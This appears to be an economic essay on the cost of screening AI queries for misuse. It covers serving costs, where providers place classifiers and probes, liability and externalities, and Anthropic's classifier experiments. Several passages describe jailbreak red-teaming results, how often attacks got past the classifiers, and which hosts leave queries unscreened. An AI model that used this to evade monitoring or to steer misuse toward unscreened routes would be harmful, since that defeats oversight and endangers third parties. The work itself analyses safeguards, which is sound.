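# The marginal cost of screening AI queries for misuse, and where screening is skipped

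## What one more AI query costs, and what screening it involves

Misuse screening automatically checks requests to an AI model, and the model's answers, for dangerous or forbidden uses, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The company that runs the model does the checking, using software separate from the model. Every check takes some computing time, so screening everything adds a little to the provider's cost per request. A provider that doesn't screen saves that money, but other people bear most of any resulting harm.

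How much skipping screening saves depends on what a query costs to serve, and analysts disagree about that cost. A query here means one request to a model and the model's answer. Providers measure queries in tokens, the units of text that models process. A token is about four characters of English.

### Four kinds of cost

A fixed cost, such as the cost of training a model, stays the same however many queries a company serves. Estimates put the cost of the computing time used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at roughly $78 million. Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more query. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of queries. Opportunity cost, which doesn't appear on an invoice, is the value of the best other use of the same computing capacity.

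A hypothetical small AI service pays $100,000 a month for a trained model and rented chips, enough for 10 million queries a month. Each query also uses a tenth of a cent of electricity, and customers pay 2 cents per query. At 1 million queries a month, the average cost is 10.1 cents and the service loses $81,000. At 10 million, the average cost is 1.1 cents and the service makes $90,000. The marginal cost is a tenth of a cent at both volumes. When the chips are full and customers are waiting, an engineer who runs a test query turns away a customer who would have paid 2 cents. The opportunity cost of the test is therefore 2 cents, twenty times its marginal cost.

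Screening costs divide up the same way. Building a classifier, a program that scores text as harmful or harmless, is a fixed cost, while running it on one more query is a marginal cost. The useful measure of this marginal cost is the screening overhead, which is the compute or price of screening a query divided by the compute or price of serving it.

### What a query costs in 2026

List prices are the easiest evidence to find. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives prices per million tokens for three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 for input (the text the model reads) and $10 for output (the text it writes). Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. Output costs more because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) finds that OpenAI charges six times as much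 for output as for input on its Sol and Luna models, and attributes the gap to physics rather than a choice about margins.

The table applies Anthropic's prices to three hypothetical but ordinary cases. The chat turn has 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. In the reasoning case, the model reads 2,000 tokens and generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which the customer pays for as output. In the agent case, the model carries out a task on its own over 100 queries, each time reading 30,000 tokens of files and history and writing 1,000.

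| List price of | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short chat turn | $0.005 | $0.01 | $0.025 |
| A long reasoning answer | $0.20 | $0.41 | $1.02 |
| An agent's task | $7 | $14 | $35 |

The agent's figures are somewhat high, because most of its input is text it has already read, and Anthropic discounts reused input. Sacra describes a real run in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each. At Opus 5.5 list prices, the run would have cost between $840, if every token were input, and $4,200, if every token were output, or about 90 cents to $4.40 per agent.

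The provider's own cost is harder to establish. *tokenalysis and john henry*, a post on the newsletter Back of Mind, cites audited OpenAI figures obtained by the writer Ed Zitron as support for the common view that big AI firms keep 40–60% of what customers pay for queries after paying the direct cost of computing the answers. If Anthropic's margin is similar, a one-cent chat turn on Opus costs the company about half a cent.

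Anthropic's filing of October 2026, made before it sold shares to the public, allows a rough check. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, an average of 48 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue. For the third quarter, Sacra gives $17.0 billion and $9.9 billion, or 58 cents. These figures include the training of new models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO*, so they are only upper limits on the compute cost of serving. Nobody outside the company can calculate a cost per query from them, because Anthropic reported neither how many tokens it processed nor what they cost, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

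A chat turn costs the provider almost nothing, but an agent's task can cost it several dollars. The lowest list prices may also understate the provider's costs. PitchBook argues that these prices are below the cost of serving a query and that borrowed money covers the difference.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By mid-2026, customers could buy the same performance for well under a dollar per million tokens. Cautious estimates put the general decline at about tenfold a year, while the research group Epoch AI has put the median nearer fiftyfold. The GPT-4 comparison is consistent with the lower estimate but doesn't prove it, since three years of tenfold declines would cut the price to between 3 and 6 cents.

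As query prices fall, a screening check whose price stays the same becomes more expensive relative to the query. Suppose a check costs a twentieth of a cent. It adds 5% to the cost of the one-cent Opus turn. On a model that charges 20 cents per million tokens, the same turn costs about a fortieth of a cent, so the check costs nearly twice as much as the query.

### Marginal cost or opportunity cost

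Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the semiconductor newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued in January 2025 that "marginal costs now exist again". He was reacting to o1, an OpenAI model that gives better answers by generating more tokens before it replies. The big internet companies had grown on the assumption that serving one more request costs almost nothing. *AI Makes Marginal Cost Real Again*, a short commentary on his post, gives the examples of one more Google search and one more item in a Facebook feed. O'Laughlin reasoned that if better answers take more computing, cost rises with use, and what a business can afford limits how good the models get. The blogger cpirrong, at Streetwise Professor, disputes the idea of nearly free AI on similar grounds, citing the power and water it needs and the capital tied up in chips, buildings and cooling.

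Ben Thompson, whose theory of internet businesses O'Laughlin had declared finished, responded in April 2026 in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. He wrote that a widget factory pays for its land and machines whether or not it makes another widget, but has to buy raw material for each one. AI has no raw material, and the electricity costs little compared with the chips. Anyone who owns the chips will run them at full capacity, so the decision that matters is what to run on them.

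Thompson's best evidence comes from Microsoft. Its cloud business, Azure, grew more slowly than investors expected, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, explained that the company had given many of its new chips to its own products and researchers. She said Azure's growth would have been over 40 percent if all of them had gone to Azure. Microsoft gave up some of that growth to use the chips in ways it valued more. Thompson saw the same shortage of chips at Anthropic and thought it was one reason the company had limited Mythos, then its most capable model, to a small group of customers.

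Anthropic's accounts, published half a year later, support his view for the short run. The company usually commits to computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it can do little to change the bill quickly. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that owes the lease on its aircraft whether or not the seats fill. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of these commitments by value. But in the third quarter of 2026 the company also bought $5 billion of short-term compute, about half its compute bill that quarter, at prices well above those in its long contracts. This was one of the main reasons a quarterly operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The purchase looks very much like O'Laughlin's marginal cost. Thompson had allowed for it, predicting that Anthropic would get more capacity at a high price.

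The disagreement is largely about time. Over a few months, the number of chips is fixed and queries compete for them. Over a year or two, providers add chips to serve more queries, and the buildings and cooling systems cpirrong mentions become part of the cost of growth. Providers also process many queries together, so one more is cheap while there is room in the batch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on serving language models and found diminishing marginal cost, but also diminishing returns to scale.

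If O'Laughlin is right, screening adds a cost to every query, so the total grows with use, and the provider must either raise its prices or accept a thinner margin. Raising prices is hard when customers already object to their bills. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

On Thompson's view, a screen with a 1% overhead gives up 1% of scarce capacity, and the cost depends on who else is waiting to use it. In the small service described earlier, the screen adds $50 a month in electricity when the chips are half empty. When they are full, it displaces about 99,000 queries, and the service loses nearly $2,000 in sales. Serving 1% fewer queries would have reduced Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 by about $170 million if the loss fell evenly on all customers.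 It probably wouldn't fall evenly, because a sensible company would cut its least valuable work first, perhaps free accounts or discounted overnight jobs, so the true figure is likely smaller.

Thompson's reasoning also implies that the same check costs some companies less than others. He argues that Meta gives up little when it serves consumers because it has no cloud business to supply. By that logic, a screen run on Meta's chips would displace little other work. This probably goes too far, since Meta also needs chips to train its models.

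### Where a provider can screen a query

Suppose a user asks a model for help growing a dangerous bacterium in quantity. The provider has several chances to catch the request.

A provider can check the input before the model starts. The usual tool is a guard model, a separate language model that works as a classifier and is normally much smaller than the one that answers. Its verdict may be a single token, so most of its work is reading, which costs less than writing. Blocking a request at this point also saves the whole cost of the answer. But the request alone may be ambiguous, because a microbiology student could send nearly the same words as an attacker, and a careful attacker will disguise the request.

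A provider can check an answer while the model is generating it and stop it partway. It can run a guard model on the text as it appears, or it can use a probe, which takes less computation. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the served model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes to choose its next token. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds very little work. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only buys answers from another company's model cannot use one.

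A check on the finished output uses the most information, because it can assess the question and the complete answer together. By then, the provider has already paid to generate the answer. The provider must also either make the user wait until the check is over or show the text as it is generated, in which case the check comes too late to withhold it.

Finally, the provider can review the account later, looking for patterns that only show up across many queries. Anthropic says three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, and many would have looked harmless on their own. The provider can run this kind of review at times when computing is cheaper, and Anthropic's discount for work without a deadline suggests how much cheaper those times are.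 Lost business may cost more than the computing. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Later review also needs records. Some hosts, companies that run a model and sell access to it, promise to keep no customer data, so they can only check a query while it is running.

Providers can combine these checks in a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute sees all traffic and passes only suspicious queries to one that uses more. If the first check has an overhead of *a*, the second an overhead of *b*, and the first passes on a share *p* of queries of similar size, the total overhead is *a* + *p* × *b*. With a 1% probe, a 20% guard model and one query in twenty passed on, the total is 2%, against 20% for running the guard model on everything. Design makes a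 similar difference in practice, with Anthropic's own measured overheads ranging from 23.7% down to about 1%.

Screening is separate from a model's own refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and the refusal is part of the model's ordinary answer. The cost of that training is fixed, and each refusal saves money because it is short. Replacing a 300-token answer with a 30-token refusal cuts the cost of the one-cent Opus turn to less than half a cent. The weakness of refusals is that the model exposed to the attacker's argument also determines whether to comply, while a separate classifier adds a second system that the attacker must fool.

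A model's safeguards can also change when it is sold under another name or run by another company. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable 5.1 for general use and as Mythos 5.1 for approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, with different safeguards on each. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the model's trained refusals come with the parameters, but a user with some skill can train them away. The developer's screening stays on its own servers. When the American host Fireworks offers Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Fireworks has to decide whether to screen the queries and pay for it.

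## Theory: when a provider gains by screening, and where it would skip

A host in Fireworks's position can compare what a screen costs with the losses it prevents. Screening one query costs *s* in computing. A share *p* of all queries is harmful, and the screen catches a share *d* of those. Each harmful answer that gets out costs the provider *L* on average, counting lawsuits, fines, lost customers and staff time. The screen also flags a share *f* of all queries, rightly or wrongly, and each flag costs the provider *k*, because someone has to review it or a customer gets annoyed and leaves. The provider gains by screening when

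*p* × *d* × *L* > *s* + *f* × *k*

Harmful answers also hurt people who have no dealings with the provider. If *H* is the loss to everyone, the provider included, society gains when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *s* + *f* × *k*

When the cost of screening is between the two left-hand sides, the screen is worth having but loses money for the company running it.

Suppose a screen costs $0.00005 per query, one query in 100,000 is harmful, the screen catches 90% of harmful queries, and flags cost nothing. The provider breaks even when *L* is $0.00005 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9), or about $5.60 per harmful answer. The small service described earlier, with 10 million queries a month, would pay $500 a month to stop 90 of 100 harmful answers.

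The $5.60 break-even loss is an average across all harmful answers. Most cost the provider nothing, because the person asking gives up, fails or never gets caught, but one $5.6 million lawsuit per million harmful answers would justify the screen. The break-even loss depends heavily on *p*, which is hard to measure, and rises to about $560 if only one query in 10 million is harmful. The catch rate matters less, since a screen that catches half of harmful queries still breaks even at $10.

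The rule doesn't include the cost of serving the query. If two models attract the same share of harmful queries and expose the provider to the same losses, a $0.00005 screen is equally worthwhile whether an answer costs one cent or a fortieth of a cent. Blocking requests early saves the cost of answering them, but with the numbers above and answers that cost half a cent to compute, this saving is only about a thousandth of the cost of the screen.

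### Why the price of the query still matters

The ratio of screening cost to serving cost can still affect what a provider does in practice, partly because providers compete on price. Thompson notes in Stratechery that marginal cost sets a floor under the price, because a company will keep selling at any price above it even if it never recovers its fixed costs. A host that screens has a higher floor than a rival selling the same model without screening. The $0.00005 screen adds half a percent to the cost of the one-cent Opus turn, but about 19% to the same turn on a model priced at 20 cents per million tokens.

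Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, measured how buyers respond to such price differences. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' queries on to many hosts. It listed 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open-weight models. By comparing hosts of the same model from day to day, they estimated that a host charging 1% more sells about 1.1% fewer tokens. At that rate, a host that raised its price by 19% to pay for screening would lose about 18% of its volume, while one that raised it by half a percent would lose about half a percent.

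An 18% loss is serious but surprisingly small for identical products. If buyers cared only about price, the more expensive host would lose all its customers. Prices for the same open-weight model vary widely between hosts, and so does speed. The estimate covers only short-run changes, and the long-run response is probably larger. A seller that always faced an elasticity of 1.1 would do best to charge about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe with so many rivals. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host by price and other attributes when the buyer doesn't. A buyer who leaves the choice to such software may never find out whether the host screens.

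Price competition between hosts is much weaker for closed models, whose developers control who may sell them. Demirer and colleagues found that different clouds charge nearly the same price for the same closed model. They also found that open-weight models cost around 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. The same screen therefore adds proportionally more to the bill for open-weight models, where hosts compete hardest on price.

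The ratio also matters if a company sets its safety budget as a share of its computing. If screening gets 2% of serving compute and the one-cent turn costs half a cent to compute, the budget is $0.0001, enough to run the $0.00005 screen twice. On the cheap model, 2% would pay for screening only about one query in ten, even if the whole price went to computing. A fixed percentage makes no sense under the decision rule, because the losses from a harmful answer don't shrink with the answer's price. But a percentage is easy to plan and defend inside a company, and overhead is usually reported that way.

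*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how racing developers divide compute between safety and performance. Performance helps a developer win, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all the competitors. In the model, α is how quickly safety improves with the compute used for it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both compute budgets by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c* to the power (α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling the budgets improves the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical competitors, cheaper compute makes the outcome safer only when θ is below α/β.

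The model covers investment in building AI systems, so it applies only loosely to screening queries. A guard model that works equally well in front of any served model resembles the low-θ case, so cheaper compute should help. If stronger models attract cleverer attackers and need bigger guard models, θ is higher, and a developer that keeps devoting the same percentage to safety will fall behind.

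When chips are short, the percentage overhead matters even to a manager who follows the rule exactly. In the small service, the screen with a 1% overhead costs $0.00001 per query when chips are idle and about $0.0002 in lost sales when they are fully used. The shortage alone raises the break-even loss from about $1.10 to about $22 per harmful answer. Thompson didn't expect the shortage to end soon. While it lasts, a screening stage that needs a lot of compute uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

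Finally, a small charge can stop people from making queries that are worth very little to them. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization, but only 17 cents for translation. On 1,000 tokens of input, a screen costing $0.00005 adds about 4% to the bill for search engine optimization and 29% to the bill for translation. Tsoy (2026) points out in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that fees per token raise the cost of each unit a business produces and so reduce its use of the model, while a flat subscription has no such effect. When users pay a flat fee or nothing, the provider has to absorb the cost of screening.

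The loss to society from these abandoned queries is small. A user who gives up a query over a $0.00005 charge valued it at no more than $0.00005 above the old price. If that price just covered the cost of serving the query, the provider loses nothing and the user loses no more than the cost of the screen. A provider may therefore skip screening to keep low-value queries, but the loss of those queries does little to justify skipping it.

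### When other people bear the loss

The gap between *L* and *H* is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide and pay. The economist Arthur Pigou described the general case in *The Economics of Welfare*, where one person provides a paid service to another and in doing so harms others who cannot obtain compensation. Businesses invest where the private return is highest, and Pigou saw no reason why the return to society should be highest there too.

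This closely fits AI misuse. A host sells an answer to a customer who uses it to write a convincing scam, and a pensioner in another country loses her savings. She doesn't know which model the scammer used, so the host's *L* for that answer is zero. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

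Pigou also discussed tenant farmers who exhaust the soil near the end of a lease because the landlord will bear the loss. A host that serves another company's open-weight model is in a somewhat similar position. If the model becomes known for helping criminals, part of the damage falls on the developer, and the host can switch to a different model. Pigou added that a tenant known for looking after land gets better terms next time. A host that sells to banks and hospitals may likewise have more of a reputation to protect than one that competes only on price.

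*L* may also be larger than *H* when rivals copy a provider's model through mass querying, at least if the copies do no harm. Thompson argues that the leading AI companies have strong commercial reasons to stop this copying, because copies weaken their pricing power and increase competition for chips. He also thinks that most other companies benefit from the cheaper copies. If providers screen according to their own losses, they will look for copying at least as carefully as for misuse that endangers strangers.

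Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, built a formal model close to the screening decision, with companies such as Facebook and Amazon in mind. In the model, some of the businesses that pay to use a platform are harmful, and the platform has to spend money on checks to find out which. The platform's other users suffer the harm, though Hua and Spier note that the analysis would be the same if the victims were bystanders. For an AI provider, the harmful business corresponds to a customer who misuses the model.

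When harmful businesses have too little at stake for higher prices to drive them away, the platform checks them only if it loses money on each one it keeps. If a harmful business brings in $20 a month and exposes the platform to $5 of expected damages, the platform keeps it. With no liability, the platform does no checking, even under the assumption that the first small amount of checking costs almost nothing. A very cheap check can therefore still be unprofitable, because the platform loses revenue from every customer it blocks.

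*L* in the decision rule should therefore be net of the provider's profit on a harmful query. That profit is about half a cent for a chat turn, which hardly changes a $5.60 threshold, but it could be substantial for whole accounts. Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5–7% of revenue gives some idea of the scale, although it includes breaches of commercial terms that endangered nobody.

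A platform might also raise its price until harmful customers leave. In Hua and Spier's model, this works only if harmful customers value the service less than honest customers do. A fraudster may value a writing tool more than a student does, and then the provider has to detect misuse directly.

Making the platform pay for harm improves its incentives, but the authors find that full liability can lead to too much checking, because the platform ignores what the blocked businesses lose. False positives give the platform less reason to check, because it loses the fees of the safe customers it blocks. The best level of liability is therefore the same as it would be without false positives, or higher. Those lost fees are part of *k* in the decision rule.

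Customers will sometimes pay for safety themselves. In Hua and Spier's version for online shops, if buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers and would suffer all the harm, the platform has enough reason to check without any liability. In Tsoy's model, the AI provider's customers are businesses, such as travel agencies, that use the same AI model in their customer service. They also bear the cost of harm, in this case when their chatbots give bad legal advice. An agency that reduces its accidents lowers its costs and takes business from the others, so competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. The AI provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the benefit its spending creates.

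Tsoy's result is evidence against the idea that competition always erodes safety, but its scope is limited. The model covers spending on training data rather than on checking each query, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies in the model also bear the losses from their own accidents. A travel agency has a strong reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but much less reason to stop a stranger from using it to plan an attack on someone else.

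### Companies too small to pay

Liability deters a company only if it has something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since a court can take no more than that. Shavell showed that under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care. Above a certain level of wealth, care rises with assets.

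Suppose one query in 100 billion leads to $1 billion of damage, and the same $0.00005 screen would catch nine in ten such queries. Screening is then worth 0.9 cents per query to society, 180 times its cost. A host with $2 million can lose no more than that, so screening is worth only about 0.002 cents per query to the host, less than half its cost. Even if the courts trace every disaster and award full damages, a host gains by screening only if its assets exceed about $5.6 million.

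The form of the law changes this threshold. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing for an accident. Shavell found that this gives companies a stronger incentive, so some with too few assets to take adequate care under strict liability will take it under negligence. The difference is largest for screens that miss many disasters. If a screen catches half of them, strict liability makes it worthwhile only for a host with at least $10 million in assets, because the host still pays for the other half. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $5 million if running that screen counts as proper care. If the screen catches 90%, the threshold falls only from $5.6 million to $5 million.

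Insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne, so they may reasonably choose not to buy it. Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and extending liability to others who can control the injurer. Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe precautions and base premiums on them. A screen is probably easier to verify than a precaution such as staff training, but an insurer would still need to know that it was switched on and worked.

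Companies can also respond to liability by moving the risk elsewhere. Hua and Spier note that organizations may use subcontractors to avoid paying for harm. A large AI company could similarly leave its riskiest customers to small hosts that have little to lose.

### Users who move to a host that doesn't screen

Some of the people a screen blocks will try another host. If they succeed there, the first provider has still avoided a loss, but society has gained nothing. Suppose four in five blocked users get what they wanted elsewhere. The screen still stops 90% of harmful answers on the provider's service, so the provider's break-even loss stays at about $5.60. But it prevents only 18% of the harm overall, so society's break-even loss rises to about $28. The value to society of one host's screen therefore depends on how many other hosts screen.

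This movement also raises the share of harmful queries at the hosts that don't screen. Suppose ten hosts of equal size each receive one harmful query in 100,000. If nine start screening and all their harmful users move to the tenth, about one in 10,000 of its queries will be harmful, and its break-even loss will fall to about 56 cents. It should then start screening too if it bears any real share of the harm. But if it has no assets worth suing for, or profits from the new customers, the harmful queries will stay there.

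Existing models of platform competition cover only part of this. Hua and Spier briefly consider two rival platforms, where each user joins one and businesses can join both. If users don't switch, the platforms check too little because they ignore the benefit to users. Fierce competition may make them check too much, presumably because users prefer the safer platform. Victims of AI misuse rarely get to choose the attacker's host, so this pressure is mostly absent. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that liability encourages a platform to invest in screening sellers who couldn't pay damages themselves. Liability is also more likely to benefit consumers when the platform faces competition, but those consumers are the platform's own customers.

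Honest users may also leave if screening raises the price, slows the answer or blocks them by mistake. Demirer and colleagues estimated that on OpenRouter, a 10% longer wait for the first token is associated with only about 1% less use. Switching hosts is easy there because buyers reach all of them through the same interface. Switching models seems to be less common. In the researchers' separate data from Microsoft's cloud, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one. A developer with a popular closed model can probably screen without losing many honest customers, but a host selling the same open-weight model as 20 others is at greater risk of losing them.

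### Six predictions

If providers follow their own costs and losses, screening should show this pattern:

1. **It is near universal where a host runs its own large model.** The screen adds little to the bill, no rival undercuts the host with the same model, and the host has a valuable name and substantial assets to protect. A major developer that left its best model unscreened would count strongly against the theory.

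2. **It is thin where the served model is as small as the classifier.** A guard model of the same size needs about as much computing to read the query as the served model does. This prediction depends on price competition, percentage budgets or low-value queries, because the decision rule alone gives no reason for it.

3. **It is thin among hosts competing on price for the same open-weight model.** These hosts have the least room to pass on the cost, and buyers can easily replace them. The prediction fails if the cheapest hosts screen as much as the dearest.

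4. **It is thin where the provider bears little of the harm.** Providers should check more carefully for copying of their models, and for errors that embarrass their business customers, than for harms to strangers that nobody will trace. New liability should lead to more screening even if the cost of computing stays the same.

5. **Providers ration or delay its costly stages.** A cheap classifier can run on everything, while large guard models and human reviewers see only a selection of queries, or see them later. Rationing should be tighter when chips are scarce.

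6. **It is absent where users run the model themselves.** Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to screen their own queries, and no host is there to do it. The screen could be free and this would still be true.

### Other explanations for the same gaps

Weaker models may pose less danger. A small model that can't explain how to culture a pathogen has a low *H*, and skipping the screen may then be right for society as well as for the host. This could produce the pattern in the second prediction even if cost had no effect. Harms that need little skill, such as harassment or simple scams, help separate the two explanations, because a small model can assist with them almost as well as a large one. The standard for a weak model also changes quickly. Very cheap models can now match GPT-4, which led the field in 2023.

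Privacy contracts may also prevent screening, since a hospital or law firm may insist that no person or automatic system examine its queries except to answer them. Screening would then be missing even on expensive models, and more often for large customers than for small ones, the reverse of what cost alone would predict. A promise to keep no records can't explain why a host also skips screening queries as it processes them.

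Some hosts may want the traffic that a screen would block. Role-play made up roughly 15% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and some of it is probably sexual or violent material that stricter providers refuse. A host that earns money from these users would lose revenue by blocking them, so its *L* for those queries is negative. If classifiers became cheaper, a host that skips screening because of its cost would start screening, but a host that wants the traffic still would not.

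## Experiments at Anthropic: overhead from 23.7% to about 1%

The decision rule takes the cost of running a screen as given. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic published three studies in which it cut this cost by about 96%. The company built the classifiers, chose the tests and worked out the costs itself. The studies also cover only one kind of harm, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they give little idea of what it would cost to screen for fraud or harassment.

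### Constitutional Classifiers, early 2025

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. These matter because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable answers at most of them.

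The constitution in the title is a list of plain-English rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, they should block help with scaling up production of a restricted chemical but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers had a model that hadn't been trained to refuse requests write questions and answers in each category. They made more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the form of known attacks, then trained existing Claude models on the resulting data to act as classifiers.

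One classifier checks the user's input, and a second checks the answer as the model generates it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and generation stops if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test of 10,000 attacks, generation stopped too late in 117.

The first version used classifiers as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them made a serious attempt, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, which would have made it very hard to sell.

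For the second version, the researchers used a smaller model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and limited the rules to chemical weapons. In an automated test, 4.4% of synthetic attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. Screening added 23.7% to the cost of serving a query. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise isn't statistically significant, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web summary of the study. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The small rise in refusals therefore seems to depend a good deal on how much the rules cover.

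In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a guarded model for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four of them got past all eight, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from Anthropic's list prices rather than measuring it on the company's chips. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the average exchange cost 6.7 cents. Between them, the two classifiers read all 19,930 tokens once and output almost nothing. At Haiku's input price of 80 cents per million tokens, that costs 1.6 cents, or 23.8% of the price of the exchange, which matches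 the published 23.7% apart from rounding.

Reading the input accounts for 97% of the screening cost, and the output classifier costs much less. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's trained refusals alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The overhead also depends on the ratio of input to output, because the served model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, while the classifiers only read. By the same arithmetic, the overhead would be 14% for the short chat turn described earlier (1,000 tokens in, 300 out), 24% for one step of the agent's task (30,000 in, 1,000 out), and only about 6% for the long reasoning answer, even if the classifier read all the reasoning.

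If the classifiers are as large as the served model, the overhead on the average exchange rises to 89%. The second prediction covers this case, where a provider serves a model no bigger than its classifier. Having a Sonnet-sized classifier reason in writing before each verdict would bring the overhead to almost exactly 100%.

If one query in 100,000 is harmful and the classifiers catch 90% of those, the decision rule implies that screening at 1.6 cents breaks even only if each harmful answer costs the provider about $1,800. The provider's own computing costs less than the list price, so the true threshold is lower, perhaps by half. It is still hundreds of times the $5.60 of the earlier example, partly because the screen is expensive and partly because the average exchange is long.

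A provider could cut the cost by using a smaller classifier, but it would catch less. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones consistently performed better. More training data and more varied data also helped. A bigger classifier costs more on every query, while a provider pays for extra training once, so a provider with a lot of traffic should prefer to train a small classifier for longer.

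The researchers also used a simple model to show why stopping only some answers can be worthwhile. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and a novice has a 95% chance of completing each one with full help and a 50% chance with half the detail. The best attacker in the trial would get full help on at most 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, which lowers the average chance per step to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Real novices can repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question, so the protection is probably much weaker.

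### Re-using the served model's work

The classifiers use most of their computation to read input that the served model reads anyway. In a 2025 study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this duplication. They looked only at users' prompts and only at biological weapons, and trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts.

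One of their methods was the probe. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token. Averaging the scores over a whole prompt works badly, because one dangerous sentence in a long document barely moves the average. The researchers did better with a running average in which the newest token counts for half:

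average at token *t* = 0.5 × score at *t* + 0.5 × average at *t* − 1

The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches.

The other method was to copy the model's last layer and retrain the copy as a classifier. The classifier shares all the earlier layers with the served model, so it adds roughly one layer of computation. The original layer isn't retrained, so the model's ordinary answers don't change.

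| Classifier | Extra compute, as % of the served model | How well it detected harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model, extra small | 0.6 | Worst of the separate models |
| Separate model, small | 2 | Slightly worse than the running-average probe |
| Separate model, medium | 9 | Better than the probe |
| Separate model, large | 25 | About the same as one retrained layer |
| Probe, running average | 0.1 (illustrative) | Between small and medium |
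| Probe, plain average | 0.1 (illustrative) | Worse than extra small |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 (illustrative) | About the same as large |

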